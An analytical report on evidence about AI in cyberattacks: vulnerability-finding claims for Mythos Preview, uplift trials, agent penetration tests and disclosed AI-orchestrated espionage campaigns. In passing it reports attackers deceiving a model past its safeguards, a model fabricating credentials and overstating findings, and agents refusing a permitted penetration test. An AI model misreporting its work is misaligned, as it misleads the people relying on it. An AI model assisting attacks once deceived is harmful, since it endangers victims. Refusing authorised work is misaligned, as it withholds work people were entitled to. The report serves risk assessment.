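In April, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie argued in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the public had seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". They mainly objected that Anthropic had not said how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. Agreement about the severity of 198 reports did not show how often this happened. If a model raises thousands of false alarms, experts still have to sort through them, which makes the model less useful to an attacker without experts.

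They also doubted that results on browsers and popular open-source programs would carry over to medical devices, industrial controls or a regional bank's own software, which look less like a model's training data. They still saw a risk to these systems, because an attacker who knew one well could supply the expertise the model lacked. They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, and asked for independent audits and published performance figures.

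Schneier was blunter after Anthropic's May update, calling the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* on Schneier on Security. He said that many journalists had uncritically repeated Anthropic's claims, and that it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. He welcomed the discovery of the flaws but found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of them. He also objected to Anthropic asking for trust while withholding the details.

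The complaint about secrecy was fair, although Anthropic had a good reason to be secretive. Security researchers normally give a maintainer about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, so the best evidence on a new model comes out months late. Anthropic's 94.2% figure partly answers the complaint about false alarms, but that rate applies to findings that reached human reviewers, whereas Schneier and Lie had asked about the model's unfiltered output.

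Much of the support for the claim that other models could do as well came from an experiment Stanislav Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort had a commercial interest in the result because he founded AISLE, which runs a rival AI system for finding and fixing flaws. He published the full transcripts, so others could check his work.

Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models, many of them open-weight. Each model answered a single request, without tools or access to the rest of the program. A reader then found that one of the models still reported a flaw in the fixed code, so Fort tested six models on that version as well.

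| Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD | 8 | All 8 recognised it |
| Explain the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw | 8 | 1 explained it fully; the others missed some or all of it |
| Judge the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each | 6 | 6 of 18 answers correct; 1 model right every time |

The smallest model to recognise the FreeBSD flaw cost $0.11 per million tokens. Fort also showed more than 25 models a short, harmless program that looked vulnerable. Some small models correctly judged it safe, while many larger and more expensive ones did not. No model was best at everything. Fort concluded that the advantage comes from the system that experts build around a model, which chooses what the model looks at and checks what it reports. He argued that many cheap models searching everywhere with such a system could find more flaws than one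 excellent model.

### Recognising, finding and exploiting

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three tasks as one: recognising a flaw in code someone has picked out, finding a flaw in a whole program, and turning a flaw into a working exploit. Fort's experiment mainly tested recognition and showed that cheap models could already recognise at least some of the showcased flaws.

Finding a flaw in a whole program is harder because almost all of the code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small units of code), five of which contain a serious flaw. A model that recognises all five but flags 5% of the sound ones raises about 500 false alarms, so 99% of its alarms are false. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objected that AISLE's models had received detailed context and hints, including which code to look at. Fort had acknowledged that his tests were not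 searches of whole programs. On the repaired FreeBSD code, his models raised a false alarm 67% of the time. That code closely resembled the flawed version, so the rate on ordinary code is probably lower, but the models would need a good system around them to be of any use.

AISLE does have such a system, and its record is better evidence about finding flaws than Fort's experiment. The system had been finding flaws since mid-2025, before Mythos Preview existed, and more than 180 of them, in over 30 projects, had received CVE records. AISLE later reported that it and Anthropic each had three CVE records in the same FreeBSD release cycle, too few to show that they are equally good. AISLE's record shows that serious flaws in important software could be found without Mythos Preview. Anthropic itself wrote in May that many generally available models could find large numbers of vulnerabilities,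 though not the most sophisticated ones. AISLE used a range of models, some of them Anthropic's, so its record is not evidence of what a small model can do alone.

Schneier's claim that Mythos Preview was no better still looks too strong. Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source code. At the two mildest levels of severity, Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The two Firefox searches may have involved different amounts of effort, and both comparisons are only with Anthropic's earlier models.

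The gap was far wider for exploits. In the same test on open-source code, Mythos Preview gained full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 never got past the third of five severity levels. In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and Opus 4.6 twice. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had been most worried by the model's skill at developing exploits, especially its ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack. Outside evidence supports the claim of an advance. The security company XBOW called the model a significant step up on its own test of web exploits. Mythos Preview also did best on two academic tests of exploit-building, though Anthropic had supported the development of both.

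Fort's experiment barely tested whether models could build working exploits. He told the models about the system's defences and asked how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. He found some of their proposals plausible, but nobody ran them to check. He wrote that the tests did not demonstrate that open models could find the flaw and build a working attack on their own. He thought Mythos Preview stood apart in the most inventive part of exploit-building, though he expected the gap to narrow if the other models had tools. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, neither Fort's work nor a second replication disputed Mythos Preview's overall performance. However, GPT-5.5 soon came close to it on AISI's attack tests.

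The sceptics are therefore right that attackers did not need Mythos Preview to look for flaws, but their evidence does not show that attackers could already do everything it could. An attacker needs a working exploit, whereas a defender can often fix a flaw without building one.

### Why the number of flaws does not measure harm

The number of vulnerabilities reported in a program can be a poor guide to how many are real. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, signed up for a free scanning service from Anthropic, which sent them 45 reported vulnerabilities in November. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers judged that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 were "just bugs", mistakes in the code with no real security consequence. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, because the suggested repair would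 have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem in curl's code, but curl's maintainers accepted only 11% as vulnerabilities. VulnCheck cited curl's early verdicts as a reason to doubt Anthropic's 94.2% rate, but whether the results conflict with that rate depends on which of these counts as confirmation. Stenberg called the reports high in quality but said they labelled problems as vulnerabilities far too readily. Anthropic had not presented the flaws as serious either, rating 44 as low and one as medium. The maintainers had also recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, and AISLE's tools already check new curl code, so fewer serious flaws may have been left to find.

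Even a confirmed flaw may do no harm. The harm depends on how many people run the software, whether an attacker can reach the flawed part, what a successful attack would achieve and how soon users install a patch. Stenberg noted that AI tools tend to find problems no user has ever run into. But Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The flaw, which the maintainers have patched, would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website, and it could have done more harm than everything in the curl reports.

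The number of flaws found may also rise because of more searching rather than more danger. If defenders do the searching and fix what they find, the software becomes safer as the number rises. As of early November, VulnCheck knew of attackers using only two of the 442 flaws whose discovery it had traced to Anthropic.

### Fixing as the slow step

Many in the security industry reply that finding flaws was never the main problem. Experts told Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, that the bottleneck is getting them fixed. Anthropic largely agrees. In October, it said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that people had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws because there were too few human reviewers.

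Someone has to confirm and report each flaw, then write and test a patch, which users then have to install. Between May and November, Anthropic sent 3,491 new reports to open-source maintainers, who released 532 patches. That is more than six reports per patch, though the true ratio is probably lower because many reports were recent and Anthropic may have missed some patches. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and volunteers do much of the work.

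Organisations can patch their own code faster. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own software. So the shortage is worst in open-source projects, whose code many other products depend on. AI can also help write the fixes, but Stenberg found that only some of the proposed patches were nearly right and most still needed human work. The Hacker News cites research by two security companies showing that AI-written patches can introduce new risks.

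Anthropic's scanning service avoids one delay by sending findings to volunteer projects without reviewing them first, but the maintainers then have to check them. Two weeks after the curl reports arrived, eleven of the bugs were still waiting for a fix, and Stenberg was thinking about leaving the programme if the findings stayed so trivial.

Delay matters because other people can find the same flaws. Between September and November, the number of findings that Anthropic's ledger marks as duplicates rose from two to 1,670. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the rise may have been less sudden than it looks. VulnCheck attributes the increase to others finding and fixing the flaws first. A criminal with a similar model could also find them and would have no reason to report them.

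## Experiments comparing people with and without AI

A test of a model working alone can overstate or understate how much it would help an attacker. A model that can find serious security flaws, or take over a small network once it has initial access, may still be of little use to a particular criminal. They may not know what to ask for, may not notice a wrong answer, or may give up when the model refuses. A skilled attacker may do just as well without it. But people can also get more out of a model than it achieves alone, by choosing a good target or helping it when it gets stuck.

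### How an uplift experiment works

An uplift experiment measures that help directly. Researchers recruit comparable people, set them the same tasks, and give AI to some of them but not to others. The result is a simple difference:

uplift = average result with AI − average result without AI

If 30% of the people with AI complete a task and 20% of the people without it do, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Researchers assign people to the two groups at random so that skill and motivation are about equal in both. If participants chose their own group, the most motivated might choose AI and succeed because of their motivation rather than the AI.

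Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), an early study, had no separate control group. Its 31 security experts and 31 novices worked for an hour with a search engine, then for another hour with a search engine and a Meta language model. Because everyone used the AI second, the study could not separate its effect from the effects of practice and tiredness.

Random assignment leaves other problems. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies on various subjects. Measured uplift depends on what the control group may use, and some studies allow only a search engine while others allow expert advice. People in the control group can cheat by opening a chatbot. Those with AI know they have it, which may affect how hard they try. Researchers can't recruit real criminals, so they use students or professionals whose motives differ.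 The model may also change during a study. One researcher on a cyber study said the same model began refusing many more requests after an update.

### The RAND trial

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a trial on lower-skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026, half with AI and half without. Some were novices, and others had technical backgrounds, some of them in security. They had eight hours for challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The challenges formed three complete attacks of differing difficulty. The AI group used chatbots running models such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's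 Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Measure | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in completing the easiest attack | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who finished a challenge, with AI compared with without | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completing the harder attacks | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

RAND found that the uplift in completed attacks was generally not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it. The differences in speed were not significant either. RAND's summary gives no ranges for these estimates, but a hypothetical example shows how wide they can be. Suppose 80 novices were split evenly into groups with and without AI, and AI raised the completion rate from 20% to 38%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from about −1 to 37 percentage points,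 so the data would be consistent with both no effect and a very large one. If the experiment also included 80 technical participants, the difference between their uplift and the novices' (13 points in RAND's data) would have a margin of error of almost 30 points either way. RAND therefore describes the evidence that novices gain more as limited.

The result is therefore weak evidence of uplift, but it doesn't show that uplift was zero. The harder attacks were too difficult to reveal much, because a task that nobody completes can't show whether AI makes success more likely. The speed comparison also covers only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, they were probably slow, so the measured gain in speed would understate the true one.

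AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack. RAND suggests that it gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every stage. If so, AI would lead more people to attempt attacks and persist with them, even if few succeed.

Refusals also affected the result. Half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down. The models in the trial had their safeguards on, whereas AISI normally switches safeguards off when it tests models working alone. An attacker using an open-weight model without safeguards might have gained more.

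The trial also measured only attackers' performance. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), an experiment with 58 people doing defensive work, participants with AI raised fewer false alarms about phishing and missed fewer intrusions. Evidence that AI helps attackers is therefore not enough to show that it increases the overall danger.

### Other evidence on novices and experts

A smaller experiment found clearer gains for novices. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight tasks, some with code written by language models and others with only the internet. On average, people with the code got 0.88 steps further (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). In a second analysis, which treated each task as one data point, a random person with the code had an estimated 59% chance of doing better than one without it. That estimate was not significant,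 because its interval of 46% to 72% included 50%.

On average, the weaker participants closed 47% of the gap to the best ones. Part of that gain could be chance, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better next time. The experiment also counted steps rather than completed attacks, so its positive result is compatible with RAND's finding.

Attackers and defenders both need reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) tested 24 novices and 24 experts on two programs of similar difficulty. Each person analysed one program with AI and the other without, in a randomly assigned arrangement. The researchers scored each person's written explanation and divided the score by the minutes taken.

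Novices scored 0.07 points per minute with AI and 0.04 without it. The paper reports an improvement of about 98%, with a 3% probability of a difference at least that large if AI had no effect. The size of the gain is uncertain because another passage gives the novices' average without AI as 0.06. Experts showed no significant change with AI, and the models' false statements sometimes misled them about vulnerabilities. Novices with AI did not differ significantly from the experts, but groups of 24 are too small to establish that they were equally good.

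Competition results are harder to interpret, and two reports on the same contest seem to disagree about which teams AI helped more. Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, ran the contest in November 2025 with 36 challenges. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it, but at 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%, which suggests that weaker teams gained more. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot and less-skilled teams did worse.

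In Hack The Box's 2025 contest, the only team to solve all 36 challenges was human. The best team with AI solved 32, though the best AI teams worked three to four times faster. The contest can't show how much AI affected the results, because nobody assigned it to teams at random, and teams that brought AI agents may have been better prepared anyway. In another Hack The Box competition in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, but the company did not attribute their ranking to AI.

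### Professionals and agents on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study, compared ten professional testers with several AI agents on a real university network of about 8,000 machines. All had permission to look for vulnerabilities, and each professional received $2,000. The comparison covered up to ten hours of work by each professional and agent. Vulnerabilities scored higher if they were more severe or technically harder to find and exploit.

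The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, coordinates several AI agents. One version, which combined models from several companies, came second with 95.2 points, behind a professional with 111.4. It reported 11 vulnerabilities, nine of them real. A version using only GPT-5 scored 53.2 and beat half the professionals, but only 55% of its reports were correct. Most of the older agents did worse than most of the professionals, and three found nothing, two of them because they refused the task.

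The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, nearly the same as the $60 an hour that the researchers used for a professional. A different version, which used GPT-5, cost about $18 an hour. The agents also had different strengths from people. ARTEMIS had trouble using a graphical interface and missed a serious vulnerability that 80% of the professionals found, but it exploited an old machine that all of them had given up on.

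This study tested how an agent performs in place of a professional. It did not measure uplift, because it didn't compare professionals using ARTEMIS with professionals working without it. The sample was too small for reliable statistical tests, and the test was shorter than a normal engagement, which lasts one to two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked, so the study can't show whether the agents would have evaded an active defence.

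### How quickly the results age

On 25 June 2026, four weeks after publishing its trial, RAND published a retest, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that runs Anthropic's models as agents, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person had to step in mainly when a process stalled.

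RAND concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now complete tasks that participants with 2025 chatbots had failed. RAND inferred this without testing new novices, and not every attempt started from scratch, because one model used progress that a different model had left on a target. The inference is still reasonable. If novices almost never complete a task alone and an agent completes it after a simple request, the uplift is close to the maximum for anyone who can start the agent and doesn't meet a refusal. For tasks like these, a model's performance alone shows a lot about how much it could help a beginner.

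The reverse-engineering experiment is also dated, because its participants used models such as GPT-4o in 2024 and 2025. In October 2026, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues gave the same two programs to nine models working alone (*Humans vs. Machines*, 2026). The tests found that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, were at most one point worse than the best human participants on a seven-point scale. Both programs were small, and the researchers expect the agents' approach of reading most of the code to become unreliable on large ones.

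AISI estimated that the time horizon of models working alone doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost fourfold between August 2025 and the publication of RAND's trial in May 2026, and more than tenfold by December. This is only a rough guide because time horizon doesn't measure uplift, but a trial's models can be well behind the best available ones by the time its results are published. The RAND trial is now mainly evidence about how much chatbots helped beginners in 2025.

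Findings that AI gives little or no uplift are the most likely to become outdated, because later models can usually do more. Findings of a large gain stay valid longer, although stricter safeguards could reduce the gain. Researchers also can't repeat a trial for a new model as easily as they can rerun a fixed test. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers must recruit new people, who will by then have more experience with AI.

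### Novices, criminal gangs and state teams

RAND's trial and *Script Kiddie Uplift* are evidence about novices. The Stanford testers and the experts in the reverse-engineering study have skills closer to those of experienced criminals, but they worked legally, so they did not have to avoid arrest. None of the experiments tested working criminals or state teams, which may spend months on one target and have their own tools. To assess these groups, analysts rely on expert judgement, as in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), or on records of real attacks.

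If AI helps novices a lot and experts little, the main threat is more attackers using known methods against poorly protected targets. Fast patching and safeguards on popular AI services would then matter most. If AI helps experts more, the number of attackers may hardly change, but skilled groups could attack more targets or get into better-defended ones. Basic protections would do less to stop them, and defenders would need to detect and respond to intrusions faster.

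AI could help novices more than experts, because it can supply knowledge that experts already have. But there are also reasons to expect experts to gain more. CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets* reports that AI agents did well when a person gave them a clear target and much worse when they had to choose targets and set priorities themselves, which suggests that a good human operator still adds a lot. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that human expertise will make the difference once everyone has the same tools.

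The group that gains less from AI can still cause more of the additional harm. Suppose 10,000 novices each attempt one attack, AI raises their success rate from 1% to 5%, and each success costs the victim £20,000. That adds 400 successful attacks and £8 million in losses. Suppose also that 50 expert teams each attempt ten attacks, AI raises their success rate from 20% to 22%, and each success costs the victim £1 million. That adds ten successful attacks and £10 million in losses. A trial would need about 6,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the experts' two-point gain, so a finding of "no significant uplift" among a few dozen experts does little to rule out a gain of that size.

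Trials that give everyone the same few tasks can also miss throughput uplift, the increase in how many targets a gang could attack with AI. Completion rates do not measure this increase, though measures of speed might give some idea of it.

Records of real misuse cover people that experiments leave out, but they have no control group. Anthropic analysed accounts it had banned and found that the share of attackers it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in one six-month period to 56% in the next. AI may have made attackers more dangerous, or more capable attackers may have started using it.

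## The public record of attacks that used AI

Most of what outsiders know about how criminals and spies use AI comes from AI developers, security firms, governments and journalists, who publish findings from investigations of real attacks.

### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

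Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved critical steps, such as moving from studying a target to attacking it. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic based its estimate partly on the number and pace of requests, which peaked at several per second, far faster than a person could type.

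However, the model's output often overstated its findings and sometimes included made-up ones. For instance, it contained login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check the results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 80–90% figure covers the attacks but not the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the software that directed the model, which people did. Suppose that building it took 200 hours and the attacks took the equivalent of 100 hours of human work, of which the model did 85. The model would then have done 28% of the total work. If the group reused the software for a second campaign of the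 same size, the model's share across both campaigns would be about 43%.

Klein thought the same work would have taken a team of about ten without AI. A state can presumably find ten skilled people, so AI mainly let the same staff attack more targets. His estimate is an informed guess, and he works for the company whose model the group used. Nobody has measured how the group performed without the model.

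### Doubts about the campaign

Many security practitioners complained that they could not check Anthropic's account. The researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces defenders use to look for the same intruder in their own systems. He also said that the attackers' methods were standard and that defenders could already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it. This may have helped those organisations, but it did not let anyone else verify the account. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated or how often people had to intervene.

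Other critics doubted that AI agents were capable of this work. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that researchers had found agents could not yet do multi-step tasks without human input and automated attacks little better than decades-old tools. This objection is now much weaker, because within five months Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network without help, although that does not prove what an older model did in September 2025. Anthropic had not described a fully autonomous attack either. It wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and *Sovereign by necessity?* attributes the attack's novelty to how the group coordinated those tools and how much it did at once.

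The security executive Dan Tentler refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Anthropic says the group misled the model about the purpose of the work. RAND's trial makes this easier to believe, because half of its participants with AI, who were amateurs with only eight hours, never had a request refused.

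Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic does compete with open models, and it recommended in its account of the campaign that defenders use more AI. But it also disclosed in that account that spies had got past its safeguards, which is bad publicity for the company.

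Anthropic could be wrong about who the attackers were and still be right about how much of the work its model did. To support the attribution to a Chinese state group, Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and activity mostly during office hours. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such a group would choose an American service whose developer could watch it, and speculated that the group wanted people to notice. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that China does not support hacking.

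### Later cases and other investigators

Ten months later, Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen.

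One suspected Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. In another case, suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used AI agents to do nearly all of the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

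Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable and new, so they aren't typical of misuse. The company also wrote that a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators, but this is a judgement made without a comparison group.

Other investigators have since published similar cases, so the record no longer depends on one developer's reports. *BOSSAI*, published by the security firm Acronis in November 2026, describes a single operator who used 12 AI agents to target organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), Microsoft in December linked an AI attack tool to an intrusion at an internet provider, in which the attacker reached subscriber records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes.

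### A public list of 289 reports

The website hackingincidents.ai collects reports of attacks that used AI. Its home page, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), listed 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026, drawn from 240 sources. Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter about security and AI, runs the site. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), he explains that he built it in a few weeks to find out how much attackers really use AI. He says it certainly has gaps and errors, and he invites corrections.

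Each entry is one operation, graded by the evidence that the attacker used AI. An entry is "confirmed" if the AI developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI and has direct evidence, such as the developer's own records. It is "strong" if a credible security firm or agency infers the use of AI from traces, such as code that looks as if a language model wrote it. It is "suspected" if AI use is plausible but the evidence is thin, second-hand or from the attacker. The list has 146 confirmed entries, 110 strong and 33 suspected. The grade covers only whether the attacker used AI, so AI may have made no difference to the outcome even in a confirmed case.

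The site also records how much of each attack the AI carried out. AI assisted a person in 197 cases, was partly autonomous in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25. The last two groups are the cases in which AI "did attack work".

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

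The early entries record different kinds of crime from the later ones. All five for 2023 involve a faked voice, face or video, and so do at least ten of the 27 for 2024. They include a fake kidnapping call, a romance fraud and callers imitating chief executives. Most are frauds against people rather than intrusions into computers, and an AI that generates a voice for a fraud would never count as doing attack work. Part of the rise from 0% to 45% may therefore come from a change in which crimes are added to the list.

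Only 57 of the 289 entries rest on two or more independent publishers. Another 201 rest on one, and the other 31 are known only through an incident database. An error in a single report can therefore go straight into the list. For example, CyberScoop's article on the 2025 espionage campaign opened by saying that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, whereas Anthropic had written that it targeted about 30 and got into a handful.

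### Why reports are not attacks

An attack enters the list only if someone notices it, finds that AI was involved and publishes the case:

reports = attacks using AI × chance that someone detects the AI × chance that someone publishes the case

Published reports of attacks that used AI can more than double even if the number of such attacks stays the same. In an invented example, attackers use AI in 1,000 attacks in each of two years. In the first year, investigators detect the AI in 20% of the attacks and publish 40% of those cases, which gives 80 reports. In the second year, they detect it in 30% and publish 59% of those cases, which gives 177.

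Whether a case is published depends heavily on a few organisations. All five entries for February 2024 concern state-linked groups that used ChatGPT, and OpenAI disclosed them together. The published cases are a small part of what developers see. Anthropic (2026) banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, nearly three times the number of entries on the list, which covers almost four years. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of these accounts used AI to make attack tools. The bans can't be counted as attacks, however, and some of the account holders may never have harmed anyone.

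Other collections have the same weakness. MIT uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. The database depends on voluntary submissions, and MIT warns that the reports vary in quality and detail.

Reporting can also distort the share of cases in which AI did attack work, because an attack run by AI makes a better story. If such attacks were 10% of the total, and investigators published 70% of them but only 10% of the others, they would make up 44% of the reports, almost the same share as in the list for 2026.

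The list could equally understate the growth. A developer can see misuse of its own service, but it has no records of an attacker running an open-weight model offline. Criminals can also hide their identity by using someone else's account. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Even so, attacks in which AI does much of the work have probably become more common. Reports of them rose from 13 to 79, and investigators would have had to become six times better at finding or publishing such attacks to explain that rise without an increase in the attacks themselves. The attacks were also most novel in 2025, so the incentive to publish each case has if anything weakened. Tests of the same models showed that they rapidly became more autonomous over the same period. The size of the increase in attacks remains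 unknown. Miessler also tracks 154 freely available tools for running attacks with AI agents, and has found published evidence of attackers using only 14 of them, seven in confirmed breaches.

### The 1% of AI-discovered flaws that attackers used

Sceptics often cite a finding by the security company VulnCheck that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities people had discovered with the help of AI, or 1.3% (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Garrity identified these vulnerabilities by combining his own record of flaws credited to Anthropic with a database from Berkeley. The overall exploitation rate was about the same, at 1.4%, so Poireault's (2026) headline, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, is accurate but makes an ordinary rate sound low.

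Garrity's 1.3% figure covers only flaws that researchers found with AI and then disclosed, mostly so that someone could fix them. It excludes flaws that criminals find with AI and don't disclose, as well as attacks in which criminals use AI to exploit flaws that people found. The figure is good evidence that disclosing flaws found with AI has not yet led to widespread attacks on those flaws, but it is almost no evidence about how often attackers use AI.

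The comparison with the overall rate is also imprecise. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-discovered flaws could plausibly lie between 0.8% and 2.2%. The overall rate is the number of flaws that attackers were newly found to be using in the first half of 2026, including ones published in earlier years, divided by the number published in those six months. The 1.3% covers a single set of flaws, many of them recent, and attackers may still start using more of them. Garrity wrote that it was too early for firm conclusions.

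VulnCheck's figures for all vulnerabilities are more useful for judging whether attacks have increased.

| Measure | Earlier | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exploited vulnerabilities | – | 495, up 10% on the previous six months |
| Newly published vulnerabilities | – | Up 45% on the previous six months |
| Exploited within 31 days of publication | 196 in 2024, 194 in 2025 | About 200 |
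| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days |
| Share exploited by the day of publication | 28.9% in 2025 | 23.4% |

Attackers were not using many more new flaws, even though they had far more to choose from. The drop in the median from 120 days to 80 could have happened because AI helped attackers build exploits faster, or because defenders noticed exploitation sooner. The number of flaws exploited in the first month held steady, which counts against a general acceleration. Garrity concluded that the impact of AI had been "real but modest".

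### Serious incidents in national figures

A national count of serious incidents doesn't depend on detecting AI, because it includes attacks whether or not they used it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) reports that the UK's NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, or 3.9 a week, up from 89 the year before. In April 2026, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the agency was still handling about four a week, according to Reuters' *UK must brace for rise in state-backed cyberattacks, security chief says* (2026).

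The rate of serious attacks in the UK stayed at about four a week over the winter, which is evidence against a large early effect from AI. It doesn't rule out a moderate one, because "about four" could mean anything from 3.5 to 4.5 a week, or 182 to 234 a year. The count more than doubled in the year to August 2025, before any widespread reports of attacks run by AI, so a rise of that size can happen for other reasons.

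A similar-looking UK figure measures suspected links to states. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) reports that in the year to May 2026 the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its supporting organisations, and believed that about three-quarters were linked to states. Horne said that many significant incidents were still possible only because organisations had neglected the basics.

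*Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, records three "highly significant" incidents between January and March 2026, the first in that category since the 2021/22 financial year. Three incidents are too few to show a trend.

By November the British warnings were much stronger. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Horne's warning of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Officials pointed to the surge in newly discovered flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Horne's warning was about future incidents, so it does not contradict the steady figures from the spring.

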